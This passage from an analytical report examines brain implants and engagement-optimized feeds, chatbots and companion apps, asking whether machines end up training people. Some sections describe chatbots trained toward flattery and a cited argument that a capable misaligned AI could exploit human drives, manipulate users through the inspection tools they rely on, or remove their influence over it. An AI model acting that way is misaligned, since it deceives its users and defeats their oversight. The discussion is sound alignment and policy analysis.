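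The same month, Neuralink said that US regulators had cleared it to begin LINK, a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application for approval. The company then had more than 30 participants. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission for a trial isn't approval of the implant, which remains experimental.

### Devices meant to write

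Neuralink also has a device that stimulates the brain, called Blindsight. It is meant to turn camera images into pulses to the visual cortex, so that blind people can see something. In the best result so far, a monkey looked towards an artificial visual stimulus in at least two thirds of trials, according to Veja's *Neuralink, de Musk, diz que implante para devolver visão a cegos*. Early users, if there are any, might see points of light and blurry shapes.

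Musk had predicted a first human implant by the end of 2025. Realitatea's *Elon Musk anunță că implantul cerebral Neuralink este aproape de lansare* (2026) reports that on December 3, 2026 he said it was coming "soon", and that nobody had yet received one.

Several other companies have turned to ultrasound to avoid opening the skull. High-frequency sound bounces off moving red blood cells, which lets a device map blood flow. Active neurons draw more blood, so the map gives an indirect picture of brain activity. Focused ultrasound instead concentrates sound on a small region, possibly a deep one, and can change how the neurons there behave. A company that is good at mapping brain activity with ultrasound may not be able to change it.

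Merge Labs is the best funded of these companies. Sam Altman co-founded it, and OpenAI was among the investors who put in $252 million. The founders told Core Memory, for *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, that they plan to combine ultrasound with proteins that would make neurons' activity easier to detect. They haven't said how they would get the proteins into the brain. Core Memory suggests gene therapy, but adds that no current version could spread widely enough. Mikhail Shapiro, one of the founders, said ultrasound could potentially also modulate brain activity, but he described that as a field of research, not a Merge product.

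OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that such interfaces will benefit from AI that can "interpret intent, adapt to individuals" and cope with noisy signals. This describes a machine that learns from a person, but not what the machine would try to achieve once it had worked out the person's intent.

Four smaller companies show roughly how far the field has progressed. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) and an announcement by Bridge Neurotech and Butterfly Network cover imaging. Gestala's *China's BCI Race Accelerates* (2026) and IBTimes Australia's *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*, about the company Subsense, also cover stimulation.

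| Company | Method | What it had to show in 2026 | What it hopes to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge Labs | Ultrasound and added proteins | A research plan and earlier work by its founders | Reach much of the brain, first in patients, then in anyone who wants it |
| Aleph | Ultrasound through the skull | A detailed image of blood vessels in a living person's brain | Read activity across the brain without surgery |
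| Bridge Neurotech | Ultrasound through the skull | A first human study, still enrolling | A wearable device for the general public |
| Gestala | Ultrasound imaging and focused ultrasound | A first product still in development | "Read and write" across the whole brain |
| Subsense | Nanoparticles through the nose and a magnetic headset | A mock-up headset that doesn't work | Read or stimulate chosen regions |

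None of these companies offers healthy people a device that stimulates their reward circuitry, and Neuralink has not announced one. Merge has not said publicly what its interface will be for. Gestala wants to reach deep circuits, and the striatum is a deep structure, so a future device might reach it. But a device that can aim sound at a region is still far from producing a reward there on demand, and the companies that talk about writing to the brain have demonstrated the least.

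### Why the rats' results don't apply to a motor implant

The operator could steer the guided rats because one wire stimulated a reward pathway. The man with a Grok agent connected to his brain has a Telepathy implant, whose electrodes sit in the motor cortex and record. They send no pulses to a reward pathway, so nobody can use them to reward him for turning left.

In *Somatosensory ECoG-based brain–machine interface with electrical stimulation on medial forebrain bundle*, researchers recorded from the whisker area of rats' cortex so that the animals could learn to control a dot. Recording only picked up the rats' signals, so the researchers had to add a separate electrode to stimulate the medial forebrain bundle and reinforce the learning.

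Blindsight would also send signals into the brain, but to the visual cortex. A flash of light could act as a cue, as the false whisker touch did. The results from untrained rats suggest that a cue alone doesn't steer an animal reliably, and a person who sees a flash on the left can decide to ignore it. The flash might become an instruction if a reward regularly followed it, but that reward would have to come from another source.

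The reward could come from the screen. A person with a motor implant still sees the cursor reach its target, reads Grok's replies and hears from friends, and any of these can be rewarding. An implant that only reads brain activity can therefore be part of a loop that reinforces its user, but the reward arrives through the eyes and ears, as it does for everyone else. For such a person, the experiments on likes, feeds and companion apps are better evidence than the rat experiments. This person may also be more exposed than most users, because someone who depends on an implant to communicate can't easily stop using it.

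## Whether these cases reverse the direction of training

If today's products reverse the direction of training that Musk hopes for, we should find that somebody other than the user sets the goal and that most of the lasting change happens in the user. The evidence for the first is good, but the evidence for the second is patchy, and in several cases the machine clearly changes more than the person does.

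### The six cases compared

| Case | Who chose the number? | Which human signal trains the machine? | Which output rewards the human? | What changes lastingly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and notifications | The company, by counting and displaying likes | None is needed | Other people's approval | Machine: nothing. Person: habits of app use that persist for weeks |
| Recommender systems | The company | Clicks, replies, watch time, return visits | The next interesting post or video | Machine: its predictions. Person: the accounts they follow, and some opinions |
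| Companion apps | The company | Staying, leaving, or asking for another reply | Curiosity, warmth, feeling heard | Machine: the model that picks replies. Person: perhaps more interest in AI companionship |
| The 2025 ChatGPT update | OpenAI | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and possibly daily return | Praise and agreement | Machine: the chatbot itself. Person: more certainty of being right, measured only straight after a chat |
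| Laboratory programs | The researchers | Earlier participants' clicks and opinion ratings | Smileys in the clicking game; arguments need not reward anyone | Machine: nothing once its training ends. Person: a small part of a changed opinion |
| Brain stimulation, as in the guided rats | The operator | None is needed, since the operator watches the rat | Current to a reward pathway | Equipment: nothing. Rat: learned responses that fade without practice |

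The person or animal receiving the rewards did not choose the number in any row. The ChatGPT update comes closest to an exception because a thumbs-up is the user's own judgment, but OpenAI decided to train on it and chose how much it would count.

The cases differ most in whether the machine learns. A like counter and a rat's backpack don't, so a machine can reinforce behaviour without learning. Feeds, companions and chatbots learn from the same people they reward. Engineers can retrain or withdraw a model within days or weeks, while people's habits and opinions shift by modest amounts. Musk's expectation that the machine would do most of the adapting therefore looks about right for these products.

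The evidence on people is strongest for habits and for the accounts they follow. It is much thinner for what they want.

### Who supplies the data and who sets the goal

One objection to calling these cases a reversal is that training runs both ways. People's clicks and ratings train the product, so users might seem to train it at least as much as it trains them.

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) model this two-way influence mathematically in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*. They treat the user and the AI as linked systems, each with an internal state, such as a viewer's tastes or a recommender's estimate of those tastes. Each system's output is the other's input. They exclude models in which only the recommender's estimate changes, because the recommender doesn't shape the viewer in those models.

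Their simplest example concerns boredom. A viewer's attention span x fades over time, but good videos replenish it:

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + yₜ

Here yₜ is the quality of the video at step t, and the viewer watches for xₜ × yₜ. If quality stays at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. Suppose the recommender then raises quality to 2 and keeps it there. Watch time goes to 4 at once, then to 6, then 7, and approaches 8. A third of the total rise is immediate, and the rest comes from the change in the viewer's attention.

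The viewer's equation stays the same whatever the recommender's goal. A designer could build the recommender to maximize watch time, earn high ratings or get the viewer to bed by eleven, and in all three cases the viewer and the recommender would shape each other.

Where a click enters a company's decisions helps show who is in charge. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of objective at a platform. At the top are company-wide goals, such as revenue or the number of daily users. Next are team goals, usually pursued over 6 to 12 months, followed by the measures that decide whether a new feature launches after a test of a week or two. At the bottom are the predictions that rank each post. A user's click changes these predictions, but not the weight that engineers give a click or the targets at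 the higher levels.

Users can sometimes influence a company's decisions directly. Enough of them protested to bring GPT-4o back, and a company has to notice if people leave. Platforms also offer settings that control ranking, but Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms only a few percent of users ever use them. They cite an internal Meta document which found that 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to turn hiding on, while 35% kept them hidden when that was the default. The company's choice of default therefore appears to have a large effect on the outcome.

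Training also runs in both directions with Neuralink's decoder, but the decoder succeeds when the cursor goes where the participant wants, so the participant supplies both the data and the goal. In an engagement-ranked feed, the company sets the goal and users supply only the data. According to Franklin and colleagues, commercial recommenders aim at behaviour such as buying or staying longer because their designers have the platform's interest in mind.

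The objection is right about the data, and "reversed" is a poor word for a loop in which both sides learn. But the fact that users train a machine doesn't mean they direct it.

### Pleasing the impulsive self

A defender of Musk could still say that nothing has gone wrong. Musk's benign scenario was an AI that tries to make the limbic system happy. Feeds and companions that people can't stop using would seem to be doing that, and the company would merely be getting paid for it.

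The word "happy" is part of the problem, because people can want something more without liking it more. Even if the products really are enjoyable, a person's impulse to watch another video can conflict with their plans.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this disagreement by giving the user two selves, an impulsive one that reacts to whatever is on the screen and a reflective one that thinks ahead. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next item without deciding anything. Otherwise, the reflective self chooses whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing what is likely to happen afterwards.

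Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, as long as it still wants more.
- W is what the time spent on one item would be worth elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness, as with potato chips.

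A session has two parts. At first the reflective self is getting something out of it. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user stays for as long as the impulsive self keeps getting hooked. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W. The expected length of the session, T, and its expected value to the reflective self, S, are therefore

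T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5, and the platform finds ways to make its content more moreish without making it any better:

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed (T) | Value to the reflective self (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
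| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement triples as the value of the session falls to zero, and just past p = 0.8 the user quits. In this version of the model, engagement is always highest at the setting where the reflective self gets no benefit. A platform that tracked only session length would see steady improvement until the user quit.

More engagement can leave users better or worse off. If better content raises q from 0.5 to 0.6 while p stays at zero, the average session grows from 2 items to 2.5 and its value rises from 4 to 5. If p instead rises from zero to one third while q stays at 0.5, the log shows the same average of 2.5 items, but the value falls to 3.5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement is nearly as good for users as maximizing their welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Maximizing engagement can also fail to maximize welfare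 when users have no impulsive self, for example when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform that wants its users to be happy but mistakenly infers what they want from their behaviour. Good intentions wouldn't solve this problem, and a company that cared only about advertising would do no better.

The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. Franklin and colleagues point out that people may feel their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives. Somebody who stays up late laughing at silly videos may be doing what they really want. Still, many people do side with their reflective selves. Most participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment, for example, set limits on their own use.

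Musk's defender is right only in the narrow sense that these products can serve a human impulse. The score they are optimized for rises with use, whether or not that use does the person any good.

Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the user and their wants stay the same while the content becomes harder to stop consuming. Their model therefore shows how a product can work against someone without lastingly changing them.

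### Users who would pay to remove a platform

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) argues that people might use something they don't value because other people use it, and not only because they lack self-control. The team ran experiments on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students, using a method that gave the students a reason to state their true price.

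The researchers first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. Active TikTok users wanted $55 on average and Instagram users $47. By the usual economic reasoning, this means the platforms make their users better off.

Then they asked about deactivating the accounts of all participants at the student's university, including the student's own. 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for this. The average TikTok user would pay $24 and the average Instagram user $6. The reason students mentioned most often for still using a platform they would rather live without was the fear of missing out.

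The two TikTok figures are consistent if being left out is worse than being on the app. The paper measures both against a world without TikTok, in which the average user would be $24 better off. The same user would want $55 to leave alone, so being the only one off the app must be about $79 ($24 + $55) worse than having no TikTok at all. It therefore makes sense for each student to stay, even though many would be happier if everyone left.

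The students might simply dislike big technology companies or seeing other people on their phones. To check, the team repeated the experiment with navigation apps, since nobody uses those out of fear of being left out. Students valued these apps less if everyone else would lose them too, but they still wanted a good deal of money to give them up.

The sample limits how well the result generalizes. Only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey and 46% of those who started the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who did may have been unusually tired of social media. Participants also thought the mass deactivation of Instagram had only about a 45% chance of going ahead, though those who thought it more likely were even keener to have the platform gone.

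Bursztyn and colleagues note that perfectly rational people could be stuck in the same way, so the trap doesn't depend on a weak will. A machine that serves each user's considered choices may therefore not fix it. Such a machine could serve every student on a campus faithfully and still leave most of them wishing it didn't exist. The trap also has less to do with training than the other cases do. It comes from having one's friends on the platform, and it might exist even if the feed were in date order.

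### The cortex exploits rewards too

This report has so far treated the brain as a model of a healthy arrangement, but people use their cortexes to make heroin, cigarettes and snacks that are hard to stop eating. These set off reward signals without delivering much of what made those signals useful to our ancestors. If training in the brain isn't one-way, then perhaps a feed that exploits its users is just a third layer doing what the cortex already does.

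I think this objection is mostly right, but it doesn't help Musk's argument. A learner trained by a reward signal learns to do whatever produces the signal. In an animal's usual surroundings, the signal comes mostly from food, warmth and company. A smarter learner can find more ways to produce it, including ways that bypass the food. If the analogy holds, a superintelligent layer rewarded for satisfying human drives would have a reason to find shortcuts and the ability to do so.

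It doesn't predict that exploitation will be the rule. Most people's cortexes don't get them addicted to anything, perhaps partly because the same body bears all the consequences. Someone who drinks too much gets the hangover and learns from it. If a feed keeps someone up until two in the morning, they are tired the next day, but that affects the feed's score only if it changes how much they use the feed. The same is true of lost friendships or unfinished work.

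Drugs and engineered snacks also usually involve some people exploiting other people's reward systems, rather than a person's cortex exploiting that person's own. The people who design a snack are seldom the ones who can't stop eating it, and they work for a company that profits when others can't stop. In this respect, the snack is more like the feed than the cortex. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a platform has finer control than any cook, like a party host who could engineer every chip to keep the guests eating.

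Some shortcuts to a reward are harmless, such as recreational sex, Musk's own example on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Contraception separates the pleasure of sex from reproduction, the result that natural selection favoured, and plenty of people are delighted with it. People don't need to defend a reward's original purpose. A better test of a shortcut is whether the person is glad of it on reflection, which engagement can't measure.

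### Whether companies must serve users to keep them

A more practical reply is that none of this can last, because people who regret using a product will eventually leave it for a competitor. A company that looks years ahead should therefore learn to give users what they value on reflection.

The industry has some evidence for this. At the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper, participants from several platforms said that many measures of content quality raise long-term retention, even though high-quality posts often get less engagement at first. When YouTube pushed "trashy" and tabloid-style videos down its rankings, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook tried the opposite for a random group of users, removing some quality terms from the ranking, most importantly the penalties for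 clickbait and for pages overloaded with ads. The group was seeing about 0.4% more posts after a month, but after two years it was less active than other users.

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, mention a similar result for notifications. When Facebook sent people only relevant notifications, they spent less time on it at first, but more than the control group a year later.

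Companies can also ask users directly. Five of the seven platforms at the earlier workshop already used surveys about individual posts, such as whether a post was worth the user's time. They train models to predict the answers and use the predictions in ranking. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a week-long test on a short-video platform in which ranking trained on questionnaires raised satisfaction, retention and watch time. The result comes from the system's own developers, and a week is too short to show much about regret. The predictions can also be weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which would account for about 4% of the variation.

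These examples show that looking further ahead can improve a feed, but it may rarely change a company's decisions. Sigerson and colleagues gathered 26 experts, including people from 15 online platforms, and most of them thought that a change that raises a measure in the short run rarely lowers it in the long run. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

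That could mean that short-term engagement is usually a decent guide to what people value. It could also mean that long-term use has most of the same blind spots, so measuring it would rarely correct the short-term figures. Companies have few chances to find out, since typical experiments last between three days and three months, and the damage from clickbait had not shown up after one month. The exceptions the experts listed include content quality, and their published examples include clickbait and notifications, which are among the things people complain about most.

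Retention is also hard to train on. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that return visits are infrequent and arrive late. Engineers therefore look for quicker signals that predict a return, and these are again some form of engagement.

The larger problem is that people can stay without being glad to. The model of the two selves shows how much retention can do. Suppose three people use the platform in the earlier example. They differ only in what the time they spend on an item would be worth to them elsewhere, which is 1 for the first, 1.5 for the second and 2 for the third. Anyone who exactly breaks even stays.

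| Moreishness (p) | People who stay | Items per person | Items in total | Total value to their reflective selves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

A company that looked only at how long its remaining users stay would choose 0.8 and lose two of the three. One that counted everyone's use would stop at 0.5, which is an improvement, but the three would still lose half of the value they could have had, because the company has no reason to stop until someone is about to leave.

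Real users also have other reasons to stay. The students who wished TikTok gone were still using it, so they would have counted as successes in any measure of retention. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Product market traps in social media* that a company can raise demand by making life worse for non-users instead of improving its product. Their 2024 paper gives the example of Apple's messaging app, which shows texts from Android phones in green bubbles, marking out anyone without an iPhone. Competition can also reward this kind of design.

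A company that wanted to maximize well-being would struggle to do it by ordinary testing, because it could barely detect the effects of its changes. Engagement is much easier to measure, with millions of data points arriving every hour. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, after changing its ranking to favour "meaningful social interaction", Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. These results don't prove that feeds have no effect on people's lives, since everyone's friends were still using the product and some harms fall on small groups.

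### A narrower claim

"Reversal" is too strong for most of these cases, since machines often learn more from people than people lastingly learn from machines. In products tuned to engagement or approval, however, a company sets the goal by choosing a number to raise. People's behaviour trains the machine towards that goal, and the machine's outputs can reinforce whatever behaviour raises the number. This may serve people's impulses quite well, but it serves their considered wishes only as far as those wishes affect the number, usually because people complain or leave. Some of the resulting habits and opinions outlast the experiments that revealed them, but nobody has yet shown that a commercial product learned to change what its users want because doing so was rewarded.

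## What the cases imply for proposals to merge with AI

Sam Altman, a well-known advocate of merging, has described machines shaping human drives. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he wrote that the merge had already started, because phones direct what people do, feeds determine how they feel and search engines determine what they think. He said the algorithms optimize for whatever their creators specify, and that he found them very hard to resist. In a footnote he compared "attention hacking" to a sugar epidemic and admitted to chasing "the dual dopamine hits of likes and outrage".

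Altman still called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He reasoned that humans and machines will come into conflict if both want to be the dominant species, so it would be better to have one team whose members all care about each other. People might join it through electrodes, or by becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". But he didn't explain how the merge he complained about would turn into the one he hoped for. Feeds already connect people to machines quite closely, and by his own account the machines still pursue their creators' goals.

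Musk put it more bluntly in August 2025, when he posted that "AI is obviously gonna one-shot the human limbic system", according to Futurism. In gaming slang, to one-shot an opponent is to beat it with a single blow. He predicted that AI would nevertheless raise the birth rate, adding that "we're gonna program it that way". Futurism doubted this, since chatbots seem more likely to isolate people than to bring them together.

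The post is flippant, so not much can be concluded from it. Still, in 2024 Musk had imagined a benign AI trying to make the limbic system happy, whereas in this post the AI overwhelms the limbic system and an unspecified "we" decides how many children should result. Some people do want more children than they have and might welcome the help, but the goal would still come from the programmers.

### Which of Musk's premises survive

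The six cases are consistent with Musk's premise that fairly simple innate circuits produce many human wants. Likes and warm chatbots reinforce behaviour because people already want approval and company.

He also seems right that a large gap in intelligence doesn't by itself stop the simpler party from directing the smarter one. But this works only if the simpler party controls the rewards, and in a commercial feed a company controls them instead of human drives. The pseudonymous forum writer niplav makes a related point in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, calling the limbic comparison "leaky" because it doesn't describe what people worry about, which is a more intelligent optimizer with goals of its own.

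The cases most weaken the claim that phones and computers already serve the same wants as the cortex. A calculator or a map does roughly what its user asks, but a company designs an engagement-ranked feed to raise its own engagement metric, and the feed satisfies the user's wants when that helps.

Musk's expectation that the machine will do most of the adapting holds up well, but it matters less than it seems to, because the side that adapts more can still get what it wants. A good car salesman may adjust everything he says to suit a customer and change only the customer's decision about whether to buy, which is the one change he wanted.

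Musk's remaining suggestion is that humans might serve as a "source of will" for AI. Today's products don't need one, because the companies that make them have already given them a purpose. Human drives could still provide that purpose in a different design, so his suggestion remains possible, but somebody would have to build that design deliberately.

### Whether a faster link gives people more command

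Musk's main argument for an implant is still speed. In September 2026 he told an interviewer that people would be too slow even for an AI willing to serve them, because human communication peaks at about 100 bits per second. He said any technology that speeds up communication will improve alignment between people and machines, the Chinese news site 每经网 reports in *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026). Alignment here means getting a machine to pursue what people want.

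A faster link would help a person give instructions to the machine. It would also give the machine more information about that person, and the effect would depend on what the machine is optimized for.

Imagine that Maria and Tom have future brain implants with identical hardware. Each implant reads brain activity but can't stimulate the brain, and sends the signals to an AI assistant that answers questions and makes suggestions on a screen. Every Sunday, Maria looks back over the week and scores her assistant on whether its help was worth the time it took. Tom's assistant is scored by its maker on whether he is still using it a month later.

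At half past ten one night, Maria and Tom both want to know when the first train leaves. Their assistants instantly interpret the question and answer it correctly, so the implants have given Maria and Tom equally good command of them. Each assistant can then stop or add something. Both have detected that their wearers find it hard to ignore news about old school friends. Maria said last Sunday that she regretted her late nights, so her assistant does best by stopping after the answer. Tom's does best by mentioning that someone he used to know has just got divorced, if evenings like this one become a habit.

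A faster link would also help Tom's assistant find out what works on him. Suppose one way of presenting a suggestion holds his attention 55% of the time and another 50%. By a common rule of thumb, telling them apart reliably takes about

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

trials of each, where p is the average chance of success and d is the difference between the two. With p at about 0.5 and d at 0.05, n is about 1,600, or 3,200 trials altogether. An assistant that sees 20 of Tom's reactions a day would need 160 days. If the implant picks up 2,000 a day, including flickers of interest he never acts on, it needs less than two.

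Maria's assistant can record just as many flickers, and they may help it predict what she will say on Sunday. But she still judges it once a week, and a better connection to a computer doesn't let her find out any sooner how the week went. Higher bandwidth therefore speeds up learning from quick reactions, which engagement metrics are built from, much more than learning from considered judgments.

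Musk has come close to this worry himself. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he granted that slow speech may be useful because people who can say only a few things have to work out what matters most. He expected them to become far more verbose with a faster data rate. He was mostly talking about padding, like the bloated apps on a modern phone. But people also leave some impulses unsaid because they have thought better of them, and a fast enough implant might transmit those too.

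Faster communication also can't close the gap Musk describes. Next to an AI that communicates at one terabit per second, a person at 100 bits per second is ten billion times slower. At 10,000 bits per second, a rate he called vastly faster than anyone can manage now, the person is still a hundred million times slower. niplav argues more generally that an implant offers a constant advantage. If it makes people twice as good at supervising an AI, the gain disappears when the AI becomes twice as capable. And if people don't yet know how to interact with an AI in a way that keeps it safe, doing the same thing faster won't help much.

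Feeds fail to give people what they want mainly because they are scored on watch time, not because human output is slow. Anyone can type "don't keep me up past eleven" in a few seconds, but that scoring doesn't reward a feed for following the request.

Bandwidth is still useful, since a faster link gives a paralysed person more control over a cursor. Musk's claim is true of Maria's implant and of Neuralink's decoder. Tom's implant is the one that should worry people, and it looks the same as Maria's from the outside.

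### Who would own the machine half

Musk's other argument is about power. Axios reported in *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines* that he said in 2018 that Neuralink's long-term aim was a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not monopolize it in purely digital form. If AI is going to be powerful anyway, giving everyone some of it in their heads sounds better than leaving all of it in a few companies' data centres.

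But everyone could have access to the technology without having control over it. Billions of people use social media feeds, and a small number of engineers decide how much a reply counts in the ranking. A person might own an implant while a company keeps the AI model on its own servers, chooses what to train it for and updates it overnight. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the people who protested had used it every day but had no copy of it.

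Musk could reply that people might run their own models. This is plausible, since researchers in several of the studies above downloaded Llama and trained it for their own purposes. An implant that worked with any model, including a model whose owner had chosen its goal, would spread power much more widely than an implant tied to its maker's chatbot. But most people would probably keep the default model, as they keep the default settings on their feeds.

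In the same interview, Musk warned that AI could produce "incredibly effective propaganda" by watching how people react online and making the message "slightly better within milliseconds". That is a fair description of training on human feedback. A link that carried people's reactions straight from the brain would give such a system better feedback than clicks do. Musk's remedy for concentrated AI would therefore also make the propaganda he fears more effective, unless someone controlled who could use the signals.

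### A machine that learns what a person's drives approve

A more hopeful version of merging starts from Byrnes's theory of the brain. A language model can already do something like the cortex's job of generating ideas, and people already have innate circuits that react to them. What's missing is a Thought Assessor for the machine, which would learn to predict how well its ideas satisfy a particular person's circuits. It might work like this:

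1. The AI proposes several plans.
2. The assessor, which has learned from the person's past reactions, predicts how they would react to each one.
3. The AI drops the plans with poor predictions and suggests or carries out the best.
4. The person's real reaction corrects the assessor, and the corrected assessor trains the AI.

Suppose the AI suggests that a man who has just retired should move to a quiet island and write. The assessor has learned how he feels after a weekend alone, so it predicts dread, and the AI suggests a shared studio in town instead. He never had to explain that he hates being alone, and he may not have known how much he hates it.

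The mechanism is nearly the same as Chai's, but it predicts a different reaction. The idea has some appeal because the assessor would learn from one person instead of an average user, and it could begin with small decisions, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice.

niplav considers a similar design in which a person with an implant becomes part of an AI's reward function. The AI shows them possible outcomes, they signal how desirable each one is, and the AI looks for ways to bring about those they rate highest. The implant might also let them follow the AI's reasoning as it happens and spot a suspicious step. Or people could do the long-term planning, where misaligned goals might do most harm, and leave short-term tasks to the machine. niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment, still thinks other approaches are more promising, but after collecting the arguments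 valued research on such interfaces about one and a half times as highly as before.

Unfortunately, human drives are easy to fool, as drugs and engineered snacks show. A strong enough AI could find many more such breaking points, and it wouldn't need bad intentions to do so. Suppose one possible plan in 10,000 exploits a drive so effectively that the assessor scores it 10, while no honest plan scores above 9. The system picks whichever plan scores highest:

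| Plans the AI considers | Chance that it picks an exploitative one |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | About 10% |
| 10,000 | About 63% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.99% |

The rows differ only in how hard the AI searches. The same assessor works well with a modest assistant but fails almost every time with a powerful one.

Reading the brain more accurately wouldn't solve this, because the drives themselves are a wrong guide to what a person ultimately wants. It may not even be possible to read those ultimate wants from the brain. niplav doubts that the brain stores final values separately from the habits and means that serve them. A very capable AI whose goals differed from the person's would also be better able to achieve its own goals if it removed the person's influence over it, so niplav concludes that merging would help only if the AI were already aligned.

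The assessor could predict a person's considered judgment, as Maria's assistant has to, instead of their drives. That would guard against exploits people can recognize afterwards, but not against a plan that changes their judgment along the way, as Bob's exposure to conspiracy theories did. The hopeful version therefore looks like a sensible way to build an assistant that people can check and switch off. It is much less convincing as the protection against a superintelligence that Musk wanted from merging.

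### Four conditions and where they fail

For people to do the training, at least four things would probably have to be true:

1. The person sets the goal and can change it.
2. The system can't stimulate their reward circuitry.
3. The system can't shape the judgments that score it.
4. The person has a real way to leave.

Setting one's own goal isn't enough. No company set targets for the woman with the electrode in her thalamus, and she still begged for limits. The condition needs to cover which of a person's wishes should determine the goal. She would have done better with a rule she had made on a calm day and couldn't cancel on impulse, much like the time limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment. People don't always need to set the goal themselves, either. Dezfouli's fairer investment program served people quite well with a goal that researchers had chosen.

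A ban on stimulating reward circuitry would have ruled out the implant that relieved a woman's severe depression. A better rule would allow such stimulation as a treatment, with a goal that patient and doctor agree on, and forbid it wherever the system's score rises with use.

Read-only access wouldn't make a system harmless, because the system could still reward people through a screen. niplav points out that read-only access would prevent an AI from directly taking someone over through their nervous system, but that the AI could still manipulate them through what they see, even through the tools they use to inspect it.

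*Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* is an attempt to study write access without touching a brain. One language model stood in for a person, and a second program read and altered its internal activity, the way Kirk and colleagues made a chatbot warmer. Alterations that worked against the task did more damage than helpful ones did good, and the researchers suggest that the risks of badly directed stimulation may be much greater than the benefits of well-directed stimulation. They may be right, but a model that already does a task well has much more room to get worse than to improve. Brains may also respond differently from language models.

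Protecting people's judgments from all change would rule out much that is good. An adviser who explains why an investment is a fraud changes the client's judgment, and the client is better off for it. Holding people to their initial judgments would also keep the unhappy poet in Carroll and colleagues' example writing poetry. Maria needs a chance to form her verdict in conditions the assistant didn't arrange. She could do so after a few days without the implant, or after talking to friends who don't have one. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, rated the flattering replies soon after reading them.

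The right to leave can be of little practical use. Students could delete TikTok, but many stayed because their friends did. The Dutch patient could have his stimulator turned off, but only if he accepted severe disability from Parkinson's. Patients can also lose support they still need. Curtis, in *Safeguarding human agency in the age of neurotechnology*, cites a 2022 Nature report on patients with brain implants whose companies shut down or withdrew support. A real exit would require either someone else who can maintain the device or another device that does the same job, as well as a way to transfer the user's settings.

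Leaving may also get harder as more people join. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes investors who expect AI to become so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. Employers wouldn't have to force anyone if colleagues with implants worked twice as fast.

Musk's plan starts with the people who would find it hardest to stop using the implant. In the 2024 conversation he said Neuralink would aim to give people with paralysis faster communication than anyone else has, and would consider implanting it in healthy people once thousands had used it for years at minimal risk. That order makes medical sense, because the benefits to people with paralysis are large enough to justify surgery. But they would also be the first to depend on a company's AI in order to speak.

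### What existing rules cover

Lawmakers have so far paid most attention to the recordings. By March 2026, ten US states had drafted bills about neural data and four of the bills had passed, according to Mondaq's *You Read My Mind*. Colorado's law, the first, took effect in August 2024. It treats information from the brain, spinal cord and peripheral nerves as sensitive, but only as part of a category of biological data that someone uses or intends to use for identification. The company in Tom's case already knows who he is and wants his signals to keep him as a user, so the law might not cover what it does with them.

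These laws would have made little difference to the commercial feeds and chatbots described earlier, because those products learned from clicks, replies and ratings. *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (Solove, 2026) argues that protecting neural data is necessary but far from sufficient, since companies can infer so much about mental activity from other data. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, written by a group that advises the European Commission on ethics, similarly argues that rules about data alone are too narrow for systems that combine AI with neurotechnology, because these systems could shape people's thinking "through continuous feedback loops". It adds that many of these abilities are still unevenly developed.

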